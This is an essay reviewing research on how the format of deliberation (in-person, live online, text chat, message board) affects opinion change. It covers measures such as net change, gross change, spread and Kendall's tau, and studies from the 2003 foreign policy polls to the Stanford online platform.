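# Online, In-Person, Live and Asynchronous Deliberation: How Format Affects Opinion Change

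## Deliberation formats and the measurement of opinion change

Organised deliberation is a way to find out what ordinary people think about a public issue after they have read about it and discussed it with people who disagree. Organisers give participants balanced information, put them into discussion groups, and survey them before and after. For a long time, this meant bringing a few hundred people together in one place for a weekend and paying for travel, accommodation, meals and moderators. Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004), in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy*, put the cost of assembling a national sample at six and sometimes seven figures.

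If the same people discussed the same issue by video or on a message board instead of in person, would they come away with the same views? *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* starts from evidence from in-person events that moderated discussion can bring people to considered judgments even on polarised issues, and it investigates an online alternative. In *Digital platforms as a new frontier for deliberative democracy*, Paulis, Kies and Östling (2026) describe the findings on the quality of online discussion as mixed and dependent on the platform and the context. Some of the confusion arises because "online" covers very different events, and because two groups can reach the same views by one measure and different views by another.

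### The steps of a Deliberative Poll

Many of the studies in this field use a method called the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised in 1988. The first one took place in Manchester in April 1994 and dealt with crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, described how it ran:

1. Interviewers surveyed a random sample of 869 British electors.
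2. They invited the people they had interviewed to a weekend event, with expenses paid and £50 on top. 301 came.
3. The organisers supplied a booklet setting out the main proposals and the arguments for and against them.
4. In Manchester the participants spent about five and a half hours in small, randomly assigned groups, with trained moderators who helped to ensure that competing arguments got a hearing.
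5. Between those sessions they questioned panels of experts for three hours and members of parliament from the three main parties for two.
6. At the end they filled in the same questionnaire again.

Participants do not have to agree on anything. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises the guidelines for moderators, who are told not to give opinions, take a show of hands, add outside information or even correct false statements.

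Deliberative Polling produces a second set of survey answers. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes represent "the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues use the term "full-consideration" for the attitudes a person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection on it. Nobody can observe such attitudes directly, so comparing two formats can show whether they lead to different opinions, but not which opinions are right.

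How much the treatment includes also matters. For the Manchester poll, Luskin and colleagues counted everything between the first questionnaire and the last, including the extra attention people paid to the news in the weeks beforehand because they knew they were going, and the conversations in corridors and bars. An online event can keep the booklet and the experts, but not those face-to-face conversations.

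### What makes up a format

Davies and Chandler (2011) listed thirteen dimensions on which a deliberation can vary in their review, *Online Deliberation Design*, including some about its purpose and who takes part. The following choices matter most for comparing formats.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Place | One room, or separate places with a link between them |
| Timing | Synchronous (everyone at once) or asynchronous (each at a different time) |
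| Medium | Speech, video, text, or a mixture |
| Moderation | A person, software, or nobody |
| Group size | A plenary, a small group, a pair, or one person with an AI interface |

Gelauff and colleagues call group size perhaps the most defining choice, since each person in a plenary gets very little time to speak. Their software, the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, works with groups of roughly 8 to 15. Moderation also varies widely. The moderator roles that Davies and Chandler list include greeter, summariser, conflict resolver and censor, so two events with "a human moderator" may have little in common. They also treat identifiability, or whether participants know who is speaking, as a separate choice, though organisers often make it unintentionally when they pick a medium.

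These choices are independent in principle, since voicemail is asynchronous speech and a live chatroom is synchronous text, but in practice they occur together. An in-person meeting is live, spoken and usually has a human moderator. A message board is remote, written and spread over days, and often has no moderator and no way for participants to see each other.

If a message-board group shifts half a point less than a group in a room, the cause could be the distance, the delay, the typing, the lack of a moderator or some combination, and a single comparison can't show how much each contributed. A result of no difference is just as hard to interpret, because extra time to think might have increased the shift while the lack of voices reduced it by the same amount.

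The first online Deliberative Poll shows how hard it is to change only one thing when comparing formats. Luskin and colleagues ran it alongside an in-person poll on American foreign policy in the winter of 2002–03. The two polls used identical briefing documents and nearly identical questionnaires, and the online groups spoke rather than typed. But the polls differed in their expert panellists, recruitment methods and types of control group. The in-person participants met for one weekend in January, while the online participants met for an hour twice a week over four weeks starting in December, as the decision to go to war in Iraq approached.

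Format also affects who takes part. Gelauff and colleagues note that a live session requires people to be free at the same time, and that attending from home suits carers and people with health constraints but can exclude those without the technology or a quiet room. They add that when it is easy to accept an invitation, it is also easy to drop out. Unless researchers randomly assign people to formats and keep them there, differences in opinion between formats may just reflect differences in who took part.

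### Measuring the change

For each person $i$ of $n$, let $y_i^{pre}$ and $y_i^{post}$ be their answers before and after deliberation, and let $\Delta_i = y_i^{post} - y_i^{pre}$ be the change.

Net change is the movement of the average:

$$\text{net} = \bar{y}^{post} - \bar{y}^{pre} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i$$

Most reports of Deliberative Polls present net attitude change first. *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, by Han, Fishkin and Luskin, gives the reason: if as many people move one way as the other, poll and election results stay the same, however much individuals have changed their minds.

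Gross change is the average size of the individual movements, ignoring direction:

$$\text{gross} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

Gross change is always at least as large as the size of the net change, and the two are equal only when everyone who changes moves in the same direction. Some studies report a cruder version. For Manchester, Luskin and colleagues gave the percentages of people who changed their answer at all, who changed sides, and who moved all the way from one side to the other.

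Change in spread shows whether opinions have drawn together or apart. The usual measure is the standard deviation,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}{n-1}}, \qquad \text{change in spread} = s^{post} - s^{pre}$$

although some researchers use its square, the variance, and *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group, which depends on just two people. It is worth checking whether a study measures spread across the whole sample or inside each discussion group. If members of a group were simply conforming to one another, the spread inside groups ought to shrink. In Manchester there were twenty groups and five policy indices, and the variance within groups fell in only 53 of the 100 combinations. Polarisation is a separate matter again: Luskin and colleagues define it as a movement of the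 average towards the nearer end of the scale, which can happen with no change in spread at all.

Opinion mixing is the newest of these measures. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, proposed it because averages and spreads cannot show whether people have changed places. Take every possible pair of participants and ask whether the one who gave the higher answer before still gives the higher answer after. Kendall's tau is then

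$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A tau of 1 means that no two participants have switched order, and a lower tau means that more pairs have. If everyone moves up by the same amount, or everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, tau stays at 1.

Ties complicate the measurement because thousands of people answering on an eleven-point scale share a few answers. Goyal and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each person's answers, the same number before and after. Two people who give the same answer as each other both times then count as keeping their order. Two who gave the same answer beforehand but differ afterwards count as a reversal about half the time, by chance. The level of tau therefore depends partly on how coarse the scale is, and taus from five-point and eleven-point questions are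 not comparable. These measures also leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey, so they miss people who formed their first real opinion through the discussion.

Knowledge gain is the increase in the share of factual questions that people answer correctly. In Manchester, the share rose from 52.0 to 61.7 per cent on seven true-or-false items. All of the rise came from the four items about the legal system, and none of the three about general politics showed a gain. A participant who starts with seven out of seven can't show any gain, though Luskin and colleagues thought such well-informed people were probably learning the most. They therefore used the final score instead of the gain to test whether learning drove changes of opinion.

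### What a control group adds

People give different answers to the same question on different days, with or without a discussion in between. Luskin and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that answers two years apart looked roughly as if a small share of respondents had stable opinions and a much larger share answered at random. This noise largely cancels out in the net change, but not in the gross change, which counts every fluctuation as movement, or in tau, which falls whenever two people with similar views happen to swap places.

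Measures of "softening", the tendency of people at the extremes to move inwards, can also mislead. Goyal and colleagues measure it as the correlation between people's first answers and their changes, with the sign reversed. If everyone answered completely at random both times, this measure would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, which a careless reader would mistake for evidence that people had become more moderate.

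The remedy is a control group of comparable people who answer both surveys without deliberating on the issue. The effect of deliberation is then the difference between the two groups' changes:

$$E = (\bar{y}_T^{post} - \bar{y}_T^{pre}) - (\bar{y}_C^{post} - \bar{y}_C^{pre})$$

where $T$ marks the people who deliberated and $C$ the controls. The same subtraction works for gross change, spread, tau and knowledge. The control group also absorbs the effect of news between the surveys and of the first survey itself, which may set people thinking.

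The effect of format is the difference between the two effects, $E_{online} - E_{in\text{-}person}$. If both formats share a control group, the control terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the two changes in opinion. Researchers can therefore compare two formats without a control group, provided they assign people at random. But they can't tell whether either format changed opinions, because two formats with no effect would also show no difference.

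### A worked example

Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10, and their answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The table shows the answers the same people, in the same order, might give after deliberating in three imaginary formats.

| Format | Answers afterwards | Net change | Gross change | Change in standard deviation | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 5, 8, 6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
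| B | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 | +1.6 | 1.6 | +0.47 | 1 |

Under format A, four people move by two points each and one stays put, so the gross change is 8/5 = 1.6. The five answers afterwards are the same five numbers as before, so the average and the spread do not change. Two of the ten possible pairs swap order (the first two people and the last two) and the other eight keep theirs, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

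A study that reported only averages and spreads would find formats A and B identical, although nobody changed their mind under B. A study that reported only gross change would find A and C identical, and one that reported only tau would find B and C identical.

The way the spread hides the movement in A follows from an identity:

$$\text{Var}(y^{post}) = \text{Var}(y^{pre}) + \text{Var}(\Delta) + 2\,\text{Cov}(y^{pre}, \Delta)$$

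For format A, this gives 5 = 5 + 4 − 4. The individual movements alone would have widened the spread, but the inward moves of the two people at the ends offset that exactly. The equation also means that whenever people move by differing amounts and the spread stays fixed, the covariance must be negative, so arithmetic alone will produce some "softening".

Real data can look a lot like format A. In the Manchester poll, average support for the death penalty went from 3.80 to 3.79 on a five-point scale, yet only 58 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times. It is impossible to tell how many of the others had reconsidered and how many had just answered inconsistently, because the poll had no randomly assigned control group.

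The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what an informed public would support needs the net change, and perhaps the spread. A study of whether a video call affects each person the way an in-person meeting does should also measure gross change and mixing, and compare each with a control group.

### What theory predicts

Theory gives many, sometimes conflicting, reasons to expect a difference between formats. People in a room can see and hear who is talking, which may help them understand one another but may also activate stereotypes. Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini (2012), in *Online versus face-to-face deliberation*, describe both possibilities. They also found arguments that anonymity frees people to dissent, makes them less polite, and makes them conform more closely to a group norm. Luskin and colleagues wondered whether online talk might be emotionally cooler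 and "more cognitive", perhaps for the better, though participants would miss what people learn about each other over meals. Asynchronous writing gives participants time to think but removes the quick signals they use to check that others have understood them. Media richness theory, which Davies and Chandler review, predicts that this loss will do most harm when people disagree about what the problem is. Video keeps more of those signals but gives people more to process at once, which may distract them. If opinions change mainly because of the briefing booklet and the experts, however, the channel people use to talk afterwards should hardly matter. Davies and Chandler cite experiments, both online and offline, suggesting that attitude change may come mainly from the briefing materials.

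### Considered opinion as a standard for AI models

Anyone who wants to judge an AI model against human opinion has to decide which human opinion to use. Ordinary polls are cheap, but many respondents have hardly thought about the question, so deliberated answers look like a better standard. They could also help in judging a model's influence. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses Deliberative Polls as a benchmark for how language models affect their users' views, on the ground that many people consider deliberation a beneficial way to change minds but would consider other kinds of persuasion manipulative. This premise needs support because, as Michael Neblo argued in *Change for the Better*, opinion changes produced by deliberation are not improvements in themselves, unless they come about mainly in the ways that theorists of deliberation have in mind, such as giving reasons. A standard that covered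 many issues and countries and kept up with events would also need far more deliberations than anyone is likely to pay for at in-person prices, so in practice it would have to rely on cheaper formats.

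## Early comparisons of online and in-person groups, 2003 to 2015

The parallel polls on American foreign policy were the first direct test of whether people who deliberate online reach the same views as people who deliberate in person. Over the next twelve years, researchers repeated the comparison with university students, a sample of Finnish citizens and more than a thousand Americans discussing healthcare.

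### The foreign policy polls of 2003

The in-person poll brought 340 people to Philadelphia from a new sample drawn by the University of California, Berkeley. The 280 online participants already belonged to a survey panel at Knowledge Networks, a market research firm that recruited random samples offline and gave its members free internet access in exchange for answering surveys regularly. About a third of the online participants had no home computer with an internet connection, according to Stanford University's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues*. The organisers gave those people a computer and a headset, and paid the others in cash.

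The online participants talked in fifteen groups, for eight hours in all. Luskin and colleagues chose speech over text because they feared that typing would put off less literate participants and hoped that hearing one another would help people bond. Participants had to request the microphone and then release it, and the software showed who was speaking and who was waiting.

The researchers combined the policy questions into nine indices, each running from 0 to 1. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 5 per cent level.

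| Index | In person, before | In person, change | Online, before | Online, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.778 | −0.007 | 0.686 | +0.029* |
| US security | 0.800 | +0.021* | 0.805 | −0.005 |
| Human rights | 0.701 | +0.026* | 0.584 | +0.046* |
| Multilateralism | 0.733 | +0.053* | 0.735 | +0.012 |
| Fighting poverty and suffering | 0.589 | +0.094* | 0.448 | +0.030* |
| Internationalism | 0.744 | +0.105* | 0.665 | +0.019 |
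| Foreign aid spending | 0.478 | +0.246* | 0.312 | +0.098* |
| Promoting democracy | 0.633 | +0.054* | 0.511 | +0.025* |
| Trade | 0.492 | −0.014 | 0.348 | +0.047* |

Four indices moved significantly in both formats, each in the same direction online as in person. Luskin and colleagues called the broad pattern "strikingly similar". But the sizes of the changes differed significantly on every index except human rights, and support for foreign aid spending rose two and a half times as much in person as online.

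The in-person group also learned more. On nine shared questions, its share of correct answers rose from 34.8 to 46.7 per cent, while the online group's rose from 36.7 to 40.6. Yet opinion change was more closely tied to knowledge online. If learning drives opinion change, the participants who knew most at the end should have moved furthest in the direction of the overall shift. Luskin and colleagues found a significant effect of this kind on five of the six indices that had shifted online, but on only one of the seven that had shifted in person. They suspected that the Philadelphia discussions had concentrated on the approaching war in Iraq and become more partisan, while only two of the knowledge questions concerned war or security.

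Opinions within the small groups drew together slightly more often in person, in 72.7 per cent of cases against 63.7 per cent online. (The paper's own table gives 65.3 per cent for the in-person groups, but that column repeats another one figure for figure, so it is probably a misprint.)

### Why parallel samples are weaker than random assignment

Differences between the two polls' results may not be due to format alone. Both polls invited random samples of the American public, but the people invited chose whether to take part. People willing to fly to Philadelphia for a weekend may differ from those willing to put on a headset twice a week, and the two groups might respond differently to the same discussion.

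Let $\Delta^{O}$ be the change a person would show after the online event and $\Delta^{F}$ the change the same person would show after the in-person one. Each participant reveals only one of the two. With $O$ and $F$ standing for the people who actually took part in each event, the observed gap is

$$E[\Delta^{O}|O] - E[\Delta^{F}|F] = E[\Delta^{O}-\Delta^{F}|O] + \left(E[\Delta^{F}|O] - E[\Delta^{F}|F]\right)$$

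The term before the plus sign is the effect of format on the online participants. The part in large brackets is the difference between the two groups if everybody had gone to Philadelphia. Random assignment makes that difference zero on average, but with parallel samples its size is unknown.

There are signs that the in-person and online participants differed before they deliberated. On seven of the nine indices, the in-person group started between 0.08 and 0.17 higher. On foreign aid spending, the starting gap of 0.166 was larger than the 0.148 difference between the two formats' effects. Interviewers put the first questionnaire to the in-person group, while the online group filled it in on a screen, which might account for some of the gap. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. A ceiling on the scale can't explain the difference on foreign aid, because the online group had more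 room to move up and still moved less. But people who accept a weekend away may be unusually open to persuasion.

Control groups could have helped if the researchers had surveyed both in the same way. The online controls answered questions before and after the deliberation, but the in-person controls answered only afterwards and were not asked the questions for three indices, including foreign aid spending, where the formats differed most. Of the six remaining indices, only internationalism differed significantly between formats at the 5 per cent level.

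Even that result is doubtful. After the weekend, the in-person participants scored 0.167 higher on internationalism than their controls, who scored 0.682. But the participants had already scored 0.744 before the weekend, so if the controls' views did not change over that time, 0.062 of the gap existed beforehand.

### A randomised experiment with students

Min (2007), in *Online vs. Face-to-Face Deliberation*, objected that the two polls had differed in many ways besides format, including their moderators, and that most online communication at the time was in text. Min recruited 81 students from communication courses at a large Midwestern university, for extra credit, and randomly assigned 27 to discussion in a conference room, 24 to a text chat and 30 to a control group that neither read nor discussed anything. The topic was whether students should be allowed to carry concealed handguns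 on campus.

Each format had three groups, every session lasted 90 minutes, and the same moderator led all six. The online participants sat in one large computer lab, facing different directions. They used their real names but could not tell who in the lab was typing. This setup removed most of the differences that complicate the foreign policy polls, including distance, so the study mainly compared speaking face to face with typing to people out of sight.

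Average opinion hardly changed in either format. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), it went from 1.52 to 1.41 in the conference room and from 2.13 to 2.17 in the chat, and neither change was significant. The issue was a poor choice for detecting a difference between formats, because the in-person students' average started only half a point above the bottom of the scale. Thirteen of the 51 students who deliberated changed their position, mostly to a stronger version of what they already thought.

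Online and in-person students gained similar knowledge scores. Out of seven factual questions, the in-person students answered 5.70 correctly on average and the online students 5.83, against 3.90 for the controls. A 95 per cent interval calculated from the published standard deviations puts the online advantage between about −0.4 and +0.7 of a question, which is a fairly narrow range for such a small experiment. But both discussion groups had read the same materials just before they talked, and the controls had read nothing. Min defends this by arguing that reading is part of deliberation. Still, the scores may mostly measure what students learned from reading, which would leave the discussion format little chance to affect them.

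Min also asked how willing students were to take part in school politics. Only the in-person group scored significantly higher than the controls, but the in-person and online groups differed by less than one point on a scale from 4 to 28, or about one standard error. This is weak evidence that meeting in person had a larger effect.

The formats differed most clearly in how students experienced the discussion. In-person students gave an average rating of 6.22 out of 7 when asked whether participants had respected differing views, while online students gave 4.96. Min read the transcripts informally and thought the chat groups had been more candid and had argued more heatedly.

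The random assignment did not go entirely to plan because some students failed to turn up and others changed their schedules at the last minute. As a check, Min reshuffled the participants and their outcome scores 100,000 times, found that differences as large as the real ones were rare, and concluded that the randomisation had been successful. But this procedure tests for differences in outcomes, so it can't show whether the groups were alike to begin with.

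### Nuclear power in Finland

Two years later, Grönlund, Strandberg and Himmelroos (2009), in *The challenge of deliberative democracy online*, compared the formats with members of the general public. They began with a one-day in-person event on whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant, and later replicated it online. For the in-person event, held in November 2006, the organisers polled and invited a random sample of 2,500 people, and 135 came (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, 2010). The participants read impartial information, questioned a panel of experts and talked in twelve small groups.

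Grönlund and colleagues studied people's knowledge and opinions about energy policy and found "considerable resemblance" between the outcomes of the two formats. They randomly assigned the in-person participants to small groups, but nobody randomly assigned people to a format, which is the same weakness as in the foreign policy polls. The events also took place at different times. Only about one in nineteen of the people invited to the in-person event came, so there was a lot of room for self-selection. Setälä and colleagues also used that event to compare two ways of reaching a group decision, which an online version would have to match.

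With samples this small, similar results are also only weak evidence that the two formats have similar effects. Even if the online event had matched the in-person event's 135 participants, a standard test would have missed a true difference of a third of a standard deviation about one time in five.

### The Community Forum trial

The largest study of the period was part of the Community Forum, a project of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015) describe a trial with 76 groups in and around Chicago, Sacramento, Durham and Silver Spring between August and November 2012. Participants discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any treatment decision, whatever the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits.

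The researchers recruited 1,774 people. Of these, 961 took part in one of four kinds of deliberation, and 377 were in a control group that read the same background materials but had no discussion. The trial could therefore separate the effect of deliberating from that of reading, which Min's could not.

| Method | How participants met | Hours | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation | In person, one session | 2 | 12 |
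| Online Deliberative Polling | Live by voice, four weekly sessions | 5 | 12 |
| Community Deliberation | Two in-person sessions, with a message board in the week between | 6 | 12 |
| Citizens' Panel | In person, over two and a half days | 20 | 24–30 |

Few people would have agreed in advance to accept whichever of the four formats they were assigned, since one took two hours and another took twenty. The researchers therefore required recruits to be willing to do at least two. They first assigned recruits at random to deliberation or to the control group, then assigned each deliberator at random to one of the formats that person was willing and available to do. About a third would have accepted any format.

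Participants in the different methods are therefore comparable only after some adjustment. For example, everyone in the Citizens' Panel had said they could spare twenty hours, while the online groups could include people who had said they could not. Carman and colleagues warn that their results compare each method with reading alone, not with the other methods. Some late recruits, many of them not from minority groups, also went straight into the control group because the deliberation places were already full. The researchers used weights to correct for the resulting imbalance in income, race and insurance. Of the people assigned to the control group, 91 per cent took part, compared with 68 per cent of those assigned to the online method.

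The next table gives each method's effect beyond that of reading, adjusted for people's starting scores and personal characteristics. Knowledge is in percentage points and attitudes are on five-point scales. An asterisk again marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Method | Knowledge | Importance of knowing the evidence | Research over the doctor's knowledge of the patient | Evidence over preferences |
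|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation | +4* | +0.04 | +0.19* | 0.00 |
| Online Deliberative Polling | 0 | +0.14* | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Community Deliberation | +3 | +0.11* | +0.22* | +0.10 |
| Citizens' Panel | +7* | +0.27* | +0.17 | +0.23* |

The online groups' share of correct answers rose by 10.7 points, but reading alone produced a rise of 8.1 points, and adjusting for starting scores removed the remaining advantage. The online groups had started with lower scores than the controls, and people with low scores tend to gain more on a second test whatever happens in between.

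Two hours of deliberation in person thus increased knowledge more than five hours online, although the difference between the two estimates is small relative to their uncertainty. The number of hours can't explain this difference, but the online participants may have forgotten some of what they read over the four weeks. The online method did no worse than the mixed one at persuading people that knowing the evidence matters, but it did worse on whether research should count for more than the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

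The Citizens' Panel had the largest effects on knowledge and on two of the attitudes, but it differed from the online method in almost every respect. It was four times as long and gave participants live access to seven experts, while the online groups heard recorded answers from three. Its 98 participants also made up only about four panels. Carman and colleagues treated individuals as independent because answers within a group were only weakly correlated, mostly below 0.02. But in a group of 26, a correlation of 0.02 would make the true standard errors more than a fifth larger than the published ones.

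All four methods included a case study on whether to choose a large, high-volume hospital over a small local one. On the three questions about that subject, no method had a significant effect beyond that of reading.

Researchers later counted how much each person had contributed in the transcripts and the message board's archive. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone in a session says the same amount and 1 when one person does all the talking. The index for word counts averaged 0.44 in the online voice groups, compared with 0.35 in the two-hour sessions and 0.37 in the in-person part of Community Deliberation, where groups were about the same size. It was 0.45 in the much bigger Citizens' Panels.

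White participants said more than others in the online voice groups and Black participants said less. The correlations were small, at 0.19 and −0.13, and the two-hour in-person sessions showed a similar pattern. Online and in-person discussion did not differ consistently by gender. Students moderated the online groups only lightly, while the in-person groups had active facilitators, so a more energetic moderator might have made participation online more equal.

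The people who used the message board also met in person, so comparing the two formats does not depend on who chose which. Among those who posted, contributions were more unequal on the board (0.47) than in person (0.35). However, posting was optional, and participants used the board mostly to ask questions and tell personal stories.

### Asking people about discussions they chose

Baek and colleagues instead analysed a survey about discussions people had joined of their own accord. In February and March 2003, interviewers telephoned 1,001 American adults, plus 500 more who had attended a meeting about a public issue. In-person discussion included anything from a neighbourhood meeting about crime to a meeting on global warming, and online discussion included chat rooms, message boards and the like. Of the 779 people who had deliberated, 674 had done so only in person, 23 only online and 82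 in both ways.

Baek and colleagues concluded that online deliberation generates more negative emotion than in-person deliberation and is less likely to lead to consensus or political action. They did not measure opinions before and after deliberation, so their survey cannot show whether either format changed anyone's mind. It does show that the two formats drew different people. Everyone who had deliberated online had internet access, compared with 77 per cent of those who had deliberated only in person. Online deliberators were also more likely to be men and more likely to be political moderates, and those who had deliberated only online had less trust in others.

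The finding on anger shows how such differences can look like an effect of format. Participants rated how often they had felt angry on a scale from 0 to 10. People who had deliberated only in person gave an average of 2.77, while people who had done both gave a significantly higher average of 3.93 for their online discussions. But those same people gave 3.45 for their in-person meetings, which was not significantly different from their online rating. Much of the gap seems to arise because people who go online to argue about politics get angry more often, including in person.

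Comparing the same 82 people in both settings removes that problem, but their online and in-person discussions also had different purposes. They reported that 65 per cent of their latest in-person meetings had reached a decision, against 34 per cent of their online discussions. They also said that reaching agreement was a more important purpose of the in-person meetings, which they attended more out of duty and because somebody had asked them to. People hold meetings about local problems to settle something, which is not usually the purpose of a chat room. Participants rated the range of views wider online, at 6.56 out of 10 against 4.80 in person, but this could again reflect the difference between a neighbourhood and the internet at large.

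The figures for people who had deliberated only online come from too few respondents to support strong conclusions. The 17 per cent who reported a decision were four people, and the 9 per cent who took some action afterwards were two. Baek and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they did not use statistical controls to rule out other explanations.

### From voice and text to video

By 2015, fairly consistent evidence showed that online and in-person discussion did not move opinions in opposite directions, but it was unclear whether online discussion moved them as far. Only one of these experiments randomly assigned people to online or in-person discussion while keeping the hours and the moderator the same. It had 51 people in its discussion groups, and its topic left little room for opinions to change.

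The evidence on learning was less favourable to online groups, but this may be due to how the meetings were scheduled. In the foreign policy polls and the Community Forum trial, the online participants met for about an hour at a time over four weeks, while most of the in-person participants met in one longer stretch. When Min gave online and in-person groups the same 90 minutes, they did equally well. No one varied the timetable and the medium separately, so the gap in learning could be due to either.

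The technology makes these results even harder to apply to a present-day video call. The foreign policy participants had to wait for a microphone before they could react to anyone, and about a third of them were using a computer they had just received. Min's students could not tell who was typing. People on a video call can see one another, but it isn't possible to tell from voice and text groups whether this would restore the respect that Min's chat groups lacked.

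## Online deliberative polls on the Stanford platform and their control groups

In 2018, a team at Stanford University began testing a video platform that runs small-group discussions without a moderator in each room. Since 2020, the platform has hosted Deliberative Polls with hundreds and sometimes thousands of participants. Several of these polls had control groups that answered the same questions before and after the discussions, so they provide better evidence that online discussion changes opinions than earlier studies did. They are much weaker evidence on whether online discussion changes opinions as much as in-person discussion does, because hardly any had an in-person counterpart.

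### How a session works

Gelauff and colleagues describe a typical session, which lasts about an hour. Everyone logs on through a web browser, usually with the same link. The software picks people at random from those who have arrived and fills one room after another, up to a size the organisers have chosen. Organisers originally assigned people to rooms in advance, but they couldn't predict who would turn up, so it was hard to keep the rooms similar in size. With the newer method, latecomers tend to end up together in the last rooms to fill, so researchers who compare rooms can't treat their membership as completely random.

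Recorded instructions explain the controls, and participants introduce themselves. They then discuss three to six agenda items, each opening with a recorded prompt. The main arguments for and against appear next to the video.

Microphones are off by default. To speak, a participant clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, after which the speaker can rejoin at the back of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which people mostly do to report a sound problem or ask for clarification. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole room to contribute. It also prompts individuals who have been silent for about three minutes. It withholds some prompts at random so that researchers can measure whether they work.

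The group has some control over the pace. Any participant can propose moving on, which starts a private vote. The proposal passes if more than half of those who answer agree, as long as at least two people do. Reminders appear when the group has used 90 and 100 per cent of an item's time, and at 120 per cent the software moves the group on regardless.

Suppose a 60-minute session has four items of equal length. The instructions take about 5 minutes and the final stage takes 15, which leaves 10 minutes per item. The group sees reminders after 9 and 10 minutes and has to move on after 12. If the first item takes 12 minutes, the other three share the remaining 28 minutes, or 9 minutes and 20 seconds each.

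In the last 15 minutes, the group writes questions for the expert panel. Each participant can submit one, and everyone ranks the list. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question points for its position in each person's ranking. The group then suggests improvements to the questions, starting with the most popular, and votes twice to choose two. Participants know the first winner before they vote again, so they are less likely to choose two versions of the same question. They then go straight to a plenary session where experts answer questions from all the rooms.

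### What replaces the moderator

The developers started from the guidelines for human moderators at in-person Deliberative Polls and looked for a technical equivalent of each. The table lists the main ones.

| Guideline for human moderators | Equivalent on the platform |
|---|---|
| Begin with introductions | Recorded instructions and an ice-breaker |
| Encourage everyone to talk | Short turns, an open queue and prompts to quiet participants |
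| Make sure both sides get a hearing | Balanced arguments on screen, and prompts that quote the least-discussed ones |
| Do not take a show of hands | Anonymous votes, on procedure only |
| Do not add information or correct false statements | No fact-checking, and only arguments that organisers have vetted beforehand |
| Get participants to talk to each other | No moderator for them to address |
| Maintain a good atmosphere | Automatic detection of abusive language, and a button for reporting other participants |

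People still supervise the discussions, but one person can watch many rooms. When the software detects possible abuse, it asks the other participants in the room for their opinion and passes the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do.

The software can't do everything a human moderator does. In Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), Ashish Goel, one of the developers, acknowledges that a person can read body language and sense undercurrents in a room. The speaking queue also changes the conversation, because someone who wants to answer a remark may have to wait while several others talk about something else. But the software can privately encourage one person to speak, which a moderator in a room can hardly do without everyone noticing.

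The platform has also changed, so two polls on it may not have had the same moderation. Prompts that quote a neglected argument were not added until May 2022. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault prevented speaking prompts from appearing on participants' screens, but the logs recorded them as shown. Using those logs to test whether prompts work would therefore give a misleading answer.

By December 2025, more than 30,000 people had taken part in discussions on the platform. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 events with at least 100 participants each, on subjects from the Chilean constitution to Nepali farm policy. The median event had 2.8 hours of scheduled small-group discussion, about half of what the first Deliberative Poll in Manchester provided. Some of the events were teaching exercises for students and were not meant to represent a population.

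### The claim of parity with human moderators

Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) concluded in an early evaluation, *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, that the platform performed "on par" with in-person deliberation. They compared an online poll about solar power, which 156 Tokyo residents attended in 2020, with two earlier in-person polls in Japan. The first, on energy and environmental policy, had 285 participants in Tokyo in 2012. The second, on snow removal, had 204 participants in Sapporo in 2014.

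Parity here refers mainly to how participants rated the event. They scored statements from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage who agreed (6 or above) minus the percentage who disagreed (4 or below), calculated from the published figures.

| Statement | In person, 2012 | In person, 2014 | Online, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discussions helped clarify my positions | 84.1 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| Everyone had an opportunity to take part | 77.5 | 62.6 | 67.3 |
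| Members took part relatively equally | 44.5 | 29.5 | 45.6 |
| There was an effort to consider opposing arguments | −14.7 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| The group covered the important aspects | 52.9 | 46.5 | 43.0 |
| I learned a lot about people very different from me | 63.7 | 71.5 | 67.4 |

The online poll has the highest total across the six rows, with 337 points against 308 and 312 for the in-person polls. But this lead depends entirely on the statement about opposing arguments, and without it the online poll's total falls between the other two. The online poll also had the lowest score of the three for helping people clarify their positions, which is probably the statement closest to opinion change.

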